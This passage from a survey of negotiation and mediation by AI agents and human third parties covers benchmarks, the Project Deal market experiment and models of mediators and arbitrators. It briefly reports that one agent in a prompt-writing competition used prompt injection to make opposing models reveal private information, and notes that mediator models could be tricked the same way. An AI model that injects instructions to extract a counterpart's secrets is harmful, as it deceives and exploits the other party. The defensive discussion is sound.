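The curve is nearly flat at first, moves quickly for a while and then flattens again. It is centred on d and covers a distance of 2b, while a determines how fast it moves and c determines when the quick part happens. The quick part lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. Shah and colleagues call the share of the talk outside it rigidity, which is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T) for a talk of T turns. Human buyers scored 0.64, which means they made most of their movement within about two of their 5.6 turns. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored 0.008, so they spread their movement over nearly the whole talk.

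These figures are less reliable than the prices. A curve with four adjustable numbers will fit five or six offers closely however the negotiator behaved. Shah and colleagues treat d as the opening offer, but the human buyers' value of $230,500 is above the human sellers' $229,500, and opening offers at those prices would have produced a deal at once. Their claim that the models open at extreme prices therefore needs the raw offers as evidence.

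Their other general claim, that bargaining does not improve with better models, rests on four small models from one company. It does not hold in TERMS-Bench, where GPT-4o-mini came last by a wide margin. But newer models aren't always better on that benchmark. GPT-5.5 earned more than GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.7 earned less than Claude Opus 4.6.

### Trade that has to create its own surplus

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) tests agents in an economy where the players have to find the surplus, whereas in a house sale it exists before anyone speaks. It adapts the board game *Sidereal Confluence*, in which each player owns machines that turn some resources into others but lacks the inputs to run them all. The players trade in open conversation, run their machines, and then make sealed bids for colonies and technologies. They bid with ships, which they can also trade. A player's score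 is the value of what it holds at the end.

When one model played every seat, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scored highest. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, as did GLM-4.7, a fairly recent model. These scores measure how much value a model can create with copies of itself. Feng and colleagues also ran 20 games with mixed models and rated the models with the Elo system used in chess. The two sets of results were related but not identical. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model that scores well with its copies may do worse in mixed games if it overpays in auctions or accepts poor trades.

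The agents mostly made mistakes in judging what things were worth, and rarely had trouble with the rules. In recorded games, some agents treated ships as worth more than their assigned value, perhaps because ships sounded scarce and important. An agent that gives up goods worth 2 for a ship worth 1 follows the rules but loses value.

A low score in this game can have several causes, including bad trades, idle machines, reckless bids or too little investment. Feng and colleagues read the game logs to tell these apart, but they don't measure how much each one lowered the score. The benchmark is therefore better at showing that a model is a poor economic agent overall than that it is a poor negotiator.

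### When one side has the better agent

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) warns that AI agents have "wildly different negotiation skills". An unequal split can come from a difference in skill as easily as from hidden information. An experimenter can tell the two causes apart by keeping each side's instructions the same and changing the model.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

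Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people and instructions. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

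People with an Opus agent also made about two more deals. Opus may not have increased trade overall, because in a mixed market it could have won deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Prices also don't show how the surplus was divided, since Anthropic did not estimate what each item was worth to its buyer and seller.

Anthropic concludes that the people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. When they chose, they had seen the results of all four runs but didn't know which models had produced them.

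The sample is too small to establish that nobody noticed. A split of 17 to 11 is in the direction one would expect if some people did, but it could easily be chance. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, and judging from the reported p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The data do rule out a large difference in how people felt, even though the difference in prices was clear.

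### Better instructions for the same task

Instructions can also make one agent stronger than another. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a table or a chair. In the main rounds, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each scenario.

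GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness about the agent's own needs. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although in the rental and job talks that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents took more of the value when they made a deal, but they were more likely to end up without one. A ranking based only on completed deals would have favoured dominant agents because it would have left out the negotiations that failed.

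The participants chose how to write their prompts, so the warmer prompts may also have had other qualities, such as careful preparation. The result is a correlation across hundreds of designs, so adding friendly phrases to a given agent might not produce the same gain. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. With only 69 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

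In some cases, a clever prompt also gave an agent an information advantage. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting instructions in its messages to make the other model reveal private information. This gave it an advantage even though the two agents had started with equal knowledge.

The competition also had the AI agents rate their satisfaction as counterparts, and warm agents received higher ratings. In a separate check, such ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with people's ratings. They accounted for about a third of the variation in the human ratings, so they are a rough guide to whether a person would feel cheated.

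### What weakens the evidence

Negotiations between copies of one model can't measure how good it is at claiming value, because its average share over both roles is 50% at every price. If GPT-4.1-mini sells to itself at $225,000, for example, it looks like a perfect buyer and the worst possible seller. Such negotiations can reveal a bias towards one role or a failure to agree, but measuring skill requires a different opponent. That opponent can be a program, though an agent may then do well by exploiting habits that no person has.

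When a benchmark includes only negotiations in which both sides can gain from a deal, a high agreement rate is weak evidence of skill. Every house sale in Shah and colleagues' study had a surplus of $10,000, so an agent that accepted any price within its limit would have had a perfect agreement rate. Such a benchmark also can't test whether an agent walks away when no acceptable deal exists.

A program can compute prices and profits exactly, but honesty, warmth and satisfaction need a judge. A language model acting as the judge may mistakenly favour certain writing styles. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the warmth scores against one author's ratings of some of the prompts. This check helps, but it could miss a bias that the author and the model share.

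The number of runs matters most for claims about rare failures. An agent that reaches a deal in three talks out of three could have a true agreement rate as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 deals out of 20, the true rate could still be as low as 86%. The 1,800 talks per model in TERMS-Bench are enough to compare averages. However, Zhang and colleagues also linked talks into longer sessions to see which agents would go bankrupt, and Grok 4.20 had only four of these sessions, one of which ended in failure.

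Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Shah and colleagues varied the two sides' time pressure and outside options across six scenarios, with and without a description of the house and recent sales nearby. Without the description, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. With it, the median was between $230,000 and $233,800, which raised the seller's share from zero to between 50% and almost 90%. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in every scenario that included the description, whichever side was stronger. A ranking of models based on one prompt may therefore change with a different prompt.

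Companies have since released stronger models than any tested here, so findings about particular models, such as GPT-4o-mini's losses as a merchant, may already have little practical use. The flaws in the measures remain even with better models, and they become more serious as agreement rates approach 100% and stop distinguishing one agent from another.

### Why pairs agree and larger groups deadlock

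In two-party price talks, recent models usually agree more than 95% of the time. In Andric's five-party talks, agents without notebooks almost never agreed. This is partly because unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group, even over many rounds. If one agent makes proposals and one other has a 30% chance of accepting each, they will agree within ten rounds 97% of the time. If four others must all accept the same proposal, each again with a 30% chance, the group will agree within ten rounds only 8% of the time.

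When two agents bargain over a price, any concession brings them closer to a deal, but when several parties bargain over several issues, a concession to one may be a new demand on another, so it doesn't always narrow the gap. Andric's talks also lacked two rules found in most price tests: an agent can accept a definite price with one command, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

These conditions seem to matter more than the number of agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually reached agreement in Sarker and colleagues' five-party games, where the agents voted on specific packages. Project Deal had 69 agents in one market and no set bargaining procedure, but the agents still closed 186 deals, each of which needed the consent of only two agents.

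## Mediators: third parties who propose but cannot decide

Andric's five-party talks stalled partly because there was no single proposal that everyone had to vote on. An outsider can supply one. Outsiders without any power over the parties can also help, for example by hearing secrets the parties won't tell each other.

### What a third party may do

| Third party | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
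| Summariser | Restates what the parties have said openly | A note-taker who reads back each side's position |
| Message carrier | Passes offers between parties, often in private | A clerk who phones each side with the other's latest price |
| Proposer | Suggests terms that either side may refuse | A family mediator who drafts a custody plan |
| Arbitrator | Sets terms that bind both sides | A panel that fixes next year's wages |

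Message carriers and proposers are both mediators, and one person often does both jobs. A summariser does less than either, since it only restates what the parties have already heard.

Researchers don't always use the word "mediator" in the same sense. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a mediator is a program that carries out trades. Agents in a simulated market submit designs for it, vote on them, and then choose for each trade whether to hand over control to it. If both sides hand over control, neither can cheat. The program protects a deal that two agents have already found but doesn't help them find one.

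### A proposal to settle on

Ada and Ben knew each other's payoffs but disagreed about fairness. Ada wanted a deal that gave them 6.67 each, and Ben wanted one that gave her 6 and him 8. Suppose a mediator suggests the deal halfway between, which gives Ada 6.33 and Ben 7.33.

The suggestion changes no payoffs, but it makes one deal stand out, so each has a reason to expect the other to accept it. Economists call such an outcome focal. The suggestion also makes holding out less attractive. When Ada's alternative was Ben's deal, insisting on her own made sense only if he was more than 90% likely to give way. If she expects him to accept the compromise, that threshold rises to 95%. For Ben, it rises from 83% to 92%.

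### Comparing limits in confidence

A mediator can also help when the parties' limits are secret. Suppose the seller in the running example, with a cost of 40, is asking for 100, and the buyer, with a ceiling of 120, is offering 60. Each thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that any price would suit both. Continuing would cost each side 10 in fees, and a deal would bring each about 40. Each side's expected gain from continuing is about 8, which is less than the 10 in fees, so both walk away and lose a surplus of 80.

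A mediator could ask each side for its limit in private and announce only whether the limits overlap. If they did, both sides would continue without knowing each other's figure. If the seller's cost were 100 and the buyer's ceiling 90, the mediator would announce that there was no overlap, and the two sides could stop before paying the fees.

However, the parties may not answer honestly. Suppose the seller will make one final offer after the announcement. She knows that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 50, 80 or 110, and that he will report it truthfully. If she reports her true cost of 40, the mediator will announce an overlap in every case, so she learns nothing. Her best price is then 80, which earns her 26.7 on average.

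If she reports 100 instead, she learns much more from the announcement. An overlap means the buyer's limit is 110, so she can charge 110. No overlap means it is 50 or 80, and she can still try a price of 80. This raises her average profit to 36.7.

The lie benefits the liar only because the talks can continue after the mediator announces that there is no overlap. If the mediator ended them then, the liar would earn 23.3, less than she would by being honest. But a mediator who suspects that a deal is possible will be tempted to let the parties try again. Even a mediator who always ended the talks couldn't guarantee that the parties would reach every beneficial deal, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit also applies to mediated bargaining.

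### Why a mediator might blur a message

In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) worked out when a mediator does better than direct talk. They used Crawford and Sobel's model, so the earlier example of the factory and its spare-parts supplier still applies. The need is again anywhere from 0 to 100, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual order and the one it prefers.

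Suppose the supplier wants the factory to order 20 extra parts. With a single direct message, the supplier can honestly say only whether the need is below or above 10. The factory then orders 5 or 55, and its average loss is 608. The best mediator would proceed as follows:

1. The supplier privately tells the mediator whether the need is below 20.
2. If it is, the mediator recommends an order of 20.
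3. If it isn't, the mediator recommends 60 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, and 20 in the remaining case.

The factory may ignore the recommendation but has no reason to, because the need averages 60 when the recommendation is 60 and 20 when it is 20. The factory's average loss falls to 533.

The occasional false recommendation makes the supplier more willing to be honest. If the mediator always passed on the truth, the factory would respond to a need below 20 by ordering 10. A supplier whose need was just under 20 would want almost 40 parts, and would claim a larger need to get 60. Since the mediator sometimes recommends 20 when the need is large, the factory orders 20 instead of 10, and the supplier no longer gains by exaggerating. The supplier couldn't add this noise itself, because it would never choose to send the low message when the need is large.

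The table shows the factory's average loss under each arrangement.

| Extra parts the supplier wants | No communication | One direct message | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 833 | 308 | 300 | 87 |
| 20 | 833 | 608 | 533 | 293 |
| 40 | 833 | 833 | 800 | 747 |
| 50 or more | 833 | 833 | 833 | 833 |

Let b be the number of extra parts the supplier wants, as a fraction of the range. The best mediator leaves a loss of b(1 − b)/3 and the best arbitrator a loss of b² − 4b³/3, both multiplied here by 10,000. Goltsman and colleagues proved that two rounds of direct talk can match the best mediator if the supplier wants no more than 12.5 extra parts. Between 12.5 and 50, no direct conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match it. At 50 or more, the two sides' interests differ too much for any third party to help.

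An arbitrator does better than a mediator whenever the supplier wants fewer than 50 extra parts. In the example where the supplier wants 20 extra, the best arbitrator lets the supplier choose any order up to 80. The factory usually ends up with 20 parts too many, which costs it less than guessing. A mediator couldn't use this rule, because a recommendation of 50 would reveal that the factory needed only 30, and the factory would order 30.

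These results apply when only one side has private information and the two sides can't pay each other. A mediator who hears private information from both sides can also help by withholding some of it.

### Preventing a fight

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides that dispute a prize and can fight over it. Each side is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a fight reduces it to 80, and each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two equally matched sides would get 40 each from a fight, while a strong side facing a weak one would get 64 and leave it 16. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's type therefore expects 52 from fighting, so it refuses an even split of 50.

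The third party would like each side to reveal its strength, but a weak side has a reason to claim to be strong. Some disputes in which both sides claim to be strong must end in a fight to discourage this. The table shows the best result each arrangement can achieve with these numbers when both sides report honestly.

| | One strong, one weak | Both strong | Overall chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
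| Arbitrator | 59.7 to the strong side | Even split 43% of the time, otherwise a fight | 14.3% |
| Mediator | 64 to the strong side 69% of the time, otherwise an even split | Even split 43% of the time, otherwise a fight | 14.3% |
| Direct talk | 64 to the strong side | Even split 18% of the time, otherwise a fight | 20.6% |

Two weak sides always split the prize evenly. The arbitrator can make a strong side accept 59.7 against a weak opponent, but the mediator can't, because the strong side could get 64 by fighting. Instead, the mediator sometimes proposes an even split without saying whether the opponent is strong or weak. A strong side that receives this proposal doesn't know whether fighting would bring it 64 against a weak opponent or 40 against a strong one. It would get exactly 50 on average, so it accepts. Its average share against a weak side is then 59.7, the same as under the arbitrator.

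Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator can always match an arbitrator in this model. Direct talk does worse here because a weak side that admits its weakness to the opponent gives up 64 every time. This increases the reward for falsely claiming strength, so more fights are needed to deter such claims.

The mediator has to meet each side privately and keep what it hears secret. It must also be willing to quit. When both sides claim to be strong, it has to walk away 57% of the time, even though an even split would leave each side 10 better off than a fight. If the parties know that it will always try for a settlement, weak sides will claim to be strong, and Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may then be no better than direct talk.

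The advantage also depends on what information is hidden. In this model, it is each side's strength, which affects what the other would get from a fight. Fey and Ramsay studied a case in which each side's cost of fighting is known only to itself, and found no advantage for a mediator who meets the parties separately. Their case is closer to an ordinary sale, where the seller's cost doesn't change what the item is worth to the buyer.

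The mediator may also know something the parties don't. *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between them in private. In an earlier version of the paper, the mediator knows more than the parties about what a deal is worth to them, and does best by limiting what each learns.

### Who mediates a used-car sale

The theory predicts that a mediator's skill and discipline matter. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, tested this in the American used-car auctions that Larsen had studied earlier. The records identify the auction-house employee who mediated each negotiation by phone, so the researchers could compare 119 mediators across 78,950 negotiations from 2006 to 2010.

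A mediator at the 25th percentile closed 40.6% of negotiations, and one at the 75th percentile closed 75.4%. Some of this gap arose because the auction houses did not assign mediators at random. Better mediators tended to get cars with higher bids and lower minimum prices, and buyers and sellers who agreed more readily. After adjusting for these factors, the gap was still about 22 percentage points, compared with about 6 when the researchers shuffled the outcomes randomly among mediators.

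The successful mediators got more deals by securing agreement in the first round, not by keeping people on the phone longer. In that round, when the seller answers the highest bid, the top third of mediators got agreement 66.7% of the time and the bottom third 34.1%. When the seller did not agree, the bottom third kept the talks going 64.3% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the top third. The bottom third's overall deal rate was 46.5%. It would have been 72.9% if they had matched the top third in the first round alone.

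Larsen and colleagues suggest that weaker mediators can't commit to letting a negotiation fail. If traders know that a mediator will keep trying, they have less reason to reveal their limits at the start, just as the seller with a cost of 40 did better by reporting 100. This explanation fits the pattern, but good mediators may simply be more persuasive. The data also contain no sales without a mediator, so they show that some mediators are much better than others but not how much a mediator adds.

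The researchers found no detectable effect on prices. They also estimate that the mediators who closed more deals increased the total gains from trade, particularly when the seller was a fleet or lease company. At least some of the extra deals therefore produced more than a marginal benefit.

### Three agents plan a festival

Huang and colleagues gave three language-model agents with incompatible norms ten rounds to plan a festival together. A third party summarised the discussion in both versions of the experiment, but proposed compromises in only one. They ran each version three times.

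With the summariser, one run's agreement score passed 8, while the other two stayed near 5. With the proposer, all three runs reached 9 or 10. Huang and colleagues call the proposer an arbitrator, but it is a mediator in the usual sense because the agents could refuse its suggestions.

The result is plausible but weak. The third party that made the proposals also scored their success. There were only six runs, four of which passed. Both failures were in the summariser's group, which would happen one time in five even if proposals made no difference.

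A ready-made summary didn't help the agents in Andric's regulation talks either, which offers some support for the idea that summaries alone do little. A better version of the festival test would include many more runs and a private question to each agent about whether it accepted the final plan.

### Simulated mediation of legal disputes

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test called AgentMediation. They simulated more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. DeepSeek-V3 played both the mediator and the parties.

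Each party states its claims, and the mediator then receives a set of facts and proposes a solution. The parties discuss it for up to five rounds before the mediator proposes a final version. The mediation succeeds only if every party accepts it. The parties also rate their satisfaction, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 100.

Chen and colleagues told either one party or all of them to follow a particular style, to see how the parties' behaviour affected the result.

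| Style | Success if one party follows it | Success if all do | Satisfaction if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 82% | 54.8 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 61.1 |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 58.7 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 44.7 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 35.0 |

A single competing party lowered the success rate from 82% to 29%, so the mediator could do little about a party determined to win. The success rate was also lower when the researchers rewrote the cases to stress misconduct by one side (36%) than when they stressed outside events such as natural disasters (68%).

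Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, accepted the final solution 97% of the time but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no assigned style. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. The satisfaction scores came from a model and are only a rough guide. In a sample of cases that experts also rated, the model's scores agreed only modestly with theirs, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

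Every dispute in the main results had a mediator, so the 82% doesn't show that mediation helped. The mediator also cited only about 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for each dispute, and 36% when it could search a legal database. A party relying on its proposal might accept less than a court would have awarded.

### AI mediators in disputes between people

Simulated parties may not get angry or feel ignored as people do. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer. The two argued about a refund, apologies and the negative reviews they had posted about each other. Each dispute had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

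| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be chance. An experiment would need about 800 disputes per group to detect a fall from 54% to 47% reliably.

The AI and human mediators did behave differently, though both could see the parties' priorities and could write after every message. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities and the human mediators at 7%. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened, but the change after a human intervened was not significant. When the two sides had different priorities, the AI seemed to help them find deals worth more in total than the human mediators did, though the evidence is borderline. A trained mediator might have done as well as the AI.

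*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three people with an AI facilitator that could suggest ways forward but had no vote. Each group held an open discussion, chose a charity unanimously, and negotiated how to divide a sum of real money under rules that gave members unequal bargaining power. For the first 144 groups, the researchers wrote the facilitator's instructions for each task.

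The researchers then had a language model write its own rules for facilitating, based on transcripts and feedback from these groups. It revised the rules repeatedly, with another model judging which version handled a given moment better. The final version had 53 rules, including to stay quiet while people were exchanging messages quickly, to avoid reopening matters the group had settled, and to ask one person one question at a time. A further 154 groups used this facilitator, called GUIDE.

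| | Written instructions | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reported friction and anger, from 1 to 5 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Groups that agreed on a valid division of money | 84.6% | 76.8% |

GUIDE spoke less, and people reported less friction. Liu and colleagues conclude that GUIDE preserved task performance, because neither fall in agreement was statistically significant. But with so few groups, the results are also consistent with a true fall of 15 percentage points in valid divisions. The two sets of groups were in separate studies, and people in the second expected less from an AI facilitator from the start. Neither study included a group without a facilitator.

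GUIDE also favors questions over numerical suggestions, because a number might anchor the group's decision. In the festival experiment, however, the third party helped by making proposals. Both approaches could be right, since a group that is making progress may need only an occasional question, while a deadlocked one may need a complete proposal. Neither experiment varied how stuck the group was, so they don't test this explanation.

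### When the mediator favours one side

The feature that makes a mediator's proposal useful also makes a biased proposal dangerous. Suppose the buyer and seller in the running example know each other's limits and are almost out of time. If the mediator proposes 100 and each expects the other to accept, the buyer does better by accepting and gaining 20 than by refusing and getting nothing. The mediator cannot impose a price, but it has shifted 20 from the buyer to the seller compared with an even split.

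Bias can also come from how the mediator behaves during the talks. People in the first set of groups Liu and colleagues studied complained that the facilitator was pushy and gave more attention to some participants than to others. Hale and Gratch warn that a language model may pick up biases from the human text it was trained on.

Developers can test for some of this bias by running the same dispute twice, swapping the two sides' names and other irrelevant details the second time. If the proposals favour the same name in both versions, the mediator is biased. To check for a bias towards sellers, they would need disputes where the two sides' positions are otherwise equivalent.

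Some bias may be useful when the mediator has information of its own. In a model by Kydd, a party follows a mediator's advice only if it considers the mediator sufficiently on its side. A buyer might ignore a neutral mediator who says that the seller won't go lower, since a mediator who just wants a deal would say so even if it weren't true. The same warning is easier to believe from a mediator who wants the buyer to do well.

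### Keeping the limits secret

A party that tells a mediator its limit risks the other side finding out. Suppose the buyer in the running example expects a gain of 40 if he tells the mediator his ceiling and it stays secret, but nothing if the seller learns it. Without a mediator, he has a 70% chance of a deal that brings him 40. He should then tell the mediator his ceiling only if the chance of a leak is below 30%.

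A mediator can reveal one side's limit just by making a proposal. If it always suggests the midpoint between the two reported limits, a buyer who reported 120 and receives a proposal of 80 can work out that the seller reported 40. If he can reject the proposal and keep bargaining, he can then offer 41, knowing that the seller would accept it.

The mediator could reveal less by rounding its proposals to the nearest multiple of 20. The buyer would then learn only that the seller's limit was between 20 and 60. But a rounded price can fall outside the range both sides would accept if that range is narrow. If the seller's limit were 83 and the buyer's were 95, the mediator would propose 80, which the seller would refuse.

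A language-model mediator adds another risk, because a party may be able to trick it into revealing what it knows. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, one agent did this to its opponents. A mediator that knew both sides' limits would be a more valuable target. Hale and Gratch gave their mediator both sides' private priorities and had it write in a chat that both could read, but their results cover emotions, points and deals, not how much its messages revealed.

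Developers could reduce the danger by keeping the limits away from the language model. Ordinary software could compare the two limits and send the model only whether they overlap. The model could still suggest terms and calm the parties down, and neither party could trick it into revealing a number it had never received. But this would not stop the parties from misreporting their limits.

### Pressure to settle

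Most mediators have a reason to prefer any deal to none. The used-car auction houses judge their mediators by how many negotiations end in a sale. Hale and Gratch paid human mediators a bonus only if the two sides agreed. In AgentMediation, a mediation counts as a success whenever all parties accept, whatever the terms.

This is harmful when no good deal exists. If the seller's cost is 100 and the buyer's ceiling is 90, a mediator who talks them into a price of 95 raises its own success rate but leaves each of them 5 worse off. Agents that give way easily are most at risk, judging by the accommodating parties in AgentMediation.

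The usual scores can miss this harm. Hale and Gratch give a party zero points for walking away and zero or more for any agreement, so an agreement can never score lower than walking away. A safer test would include disputes in which the parties should walk away, and would credit the mediator for ending those talks.

Even that test would penalise the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model, because it must sometimes abandon a dispute when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Its willingness to quit gives the parties less reason to lie, which prevents more fights overall, but this benefit is visible only across many disputes.

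## Arbitrators: third parties who decide

If the buyer and seller in the running example can't agree, an arbitrator can order a sale at 80. The order saves the whole surplus and ends the dispute, so neither side gains by holding out. But if the seller's cost is 100 and the buyer's ceiling is 90, an arbitrator can force them into a losing deal that a mediator could only recommend.

### Deciding without knowing the values

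An arbitrator who doesn't know the cost and the ceiling can't tell these two cases apart. Suppose the cost and the ceiling are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If the arbitrator always ordered a sale, half of the orders would create a gain and half an equally large loss, so the two sides together would gain nothing on average.

She can do better by asking the seller to report a cost, c, and the buyer to report a value, v. The item changes hands only if v is above c, but in every case the buyer pays the seller

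25 + (v² − c²)/200.

If the buyer values the item at 90 and the seller's cost is 30, the buyer pays 61 and each side gains about 30. The buyer does best by reporting his true value if the seller is honest. If he reports a value of r, he gets the item r% of the time and adds r²/200 to his payment, so his expected gain is highest when r equals his true value. The same reasoning applies to the seller.

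Under this rule, every beneficial trade happens without outside money. This is possible despite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem because nobody can opt out. A buyer with a value of 20 loses about 6 on average. If the seller's cost is 60, that buyer pays 9 and gets nothing.

Such a formula requires the arbitrator to know how likely each cost and value is. Real arbitrators instead study contracts, invoices and comparable deals, and the parties decide what to show them. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) model a dispute in which both parties know the merits of the case and the arbitrator does not. Each party can spend money to make its claim look stronger, and the arbitrator allows for the exaggeration. An arbitration system can therefore waste money both through wrong awards and through the parties' efforts to influence them.

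People accept these risks partly because they often agree to arbitration in a contract, before they know what they will disagree about. A forced loss is also less likely when the parties will keep dealing with each other anyway and need only settle the terms, as an employer and a union usually do.

### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any terms. In 1966, Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits an offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If the offers are 70 and 100 and the arbitrator thinks 82 is fair, a conventional arbitrator can order 82, but a final-offer arbitrator has to choose 70, the closer offer.

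Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for salary disputes since 1975 (Powers, 2015, *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*). Several American states use it for police and firefighters, who have no right to strike. Since 2022, the United States has also used it for disputes over medical bills from providers outside a patient's insurance network.

Stevens hoped that the risk of losing outright would make both sides more reasonable. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out how reasonable they should be. In his model, neither side knows exactly what the arbitrator will consider fair, but they agree on how likely each possible figure is.

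Let the buyer offer a and the seller ask for b, and let m be the midpoint between them. F(m) is the probability that the arbitrator's fair price is below m, in which case she chooses the buyer's offer. The expected price is

aF(m) + b(1 − F(m)).

If the buyer raises his offer by 1, he pays 1 more whenever he wins, which happens with probability F(m). But the midpoint rises by half a unit, so his chance of winning rises by about f(m)/2, where f(m) is the probability density at m. Each extra win saves him b − a. At his best offer, the cost and the saving are equal:

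F(m) = (b − a)f(m)/2.

For the seller, the same reasoning gives

1 − F(m) = (b − a)f(m)/2.

The right-hand sides match, so F(m) must be 1/2. The midpoint between the offers is therefore the median of the arbitrator's possible fair prices. Adding the two equations gives the distance between the offers:

b − a = 1/f(m).

If the fair price follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the density at 80 is about 0.04 and the gap between the two offers is about 25. The buyer offers 67.5 and the seller asks for 92.5. If the buyer raised his offer to 68.5, he would pay 1 more whenever he won, which happens half the time, so the raise would cost him 0.5 on average. It would also increase his chance of winning by two percentage points, and each extra win would save him 25, so he would save the same 0.5 on average.

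The two sides do not both offer 80, even though they know it is the most likely fair price. In *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration: There Is No Median Convergence* (1983), Brams and Merrill worked out the conditions under which such an equilibrium exists. The gap between the offers shrinks as the arbitrator becomes more predictable. With a standard deviation of 5, the offers are 73.7 and 86.3. If both sides know exactly which price the arbitrator considers fair, they both offer it. Vincent Crawford showed in 1979 that the two kinds of arbitration then lead to the same result.

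### Why anyone would settle first

The expected price in this example is 80 under either system. If arbitration were free and neither side minded risk, the seller would refuse anything below 80 and the buyer anything above it. If arbitration instead cost each side 5, both would rather settle at any price between 75 and 85. In Andric's five-party talks, an authority decided unresolved issues at no cost to the agents, so they didn't have this reason to settle.

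Risk has a similar effect on risk-averse parties. A conventional award in the example has a standard deviation of 10. A final-offer award is either 67.5 or 92.5, a standard deviation of 12.5, so risk-averse parties have somewhat more reason to avoid it. Farber found that uncertainty about the arbitrator widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to arbitration, but also pushes their final offers apart. Unpredictable arbitrators might therefore have fewer cases to decide and more extreme offers to choose from. The more risk-averse party makes the more moderate offer, so it wins more often but on worse terms.

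These results assume that the two sides agree about what the arbitrator is likely to think. Suppose instead that the buyer believes the fair price averages 75, the seller believes it averages 85, and each assumes the other shares its view. By Farber's rule, the buyer offers 62.5 and the seller asks for 97.5. The midpoint is 80, so each thinks it has a 69% chance of winning. The buyer expects to pay about 73 and the seller expects to get about 87. A settlement can suit both only if their combined fees exceed 13, compared with 10 under conventional arbitration.

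Dickinson's *The Chilling Effect of Optimism* reports that optimistic laboratory bargainers did make final offers that were further apart. The optimism in the example is also realistic. According to Bazerman and Farber, bargainers put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their own offer at 68%, although the two sides' true chances can't add up to more than 100%.

When a dispute covers several issues, the rules may let the arbitrator choose between the offers on each issue or require her to accept one side's whole package. Stevens warned against packages because the arbitrator might have to choose between two unworkable ones. Powers argues that packages make offers more moderate. If the fair figures for two issues each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.5, his formulas put each side's offer on an issue 12.5 from the expected fair figure when the arbitrator rules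 issue by issue, and 10.9 when she must choose a package. With packages, a party that asks for too much on one issue risks losing both. The model assumes that both sides value the issues equally, so it leaves out trades in which each side gives way on what it cares about less.

### Do arbitrators split the difference?

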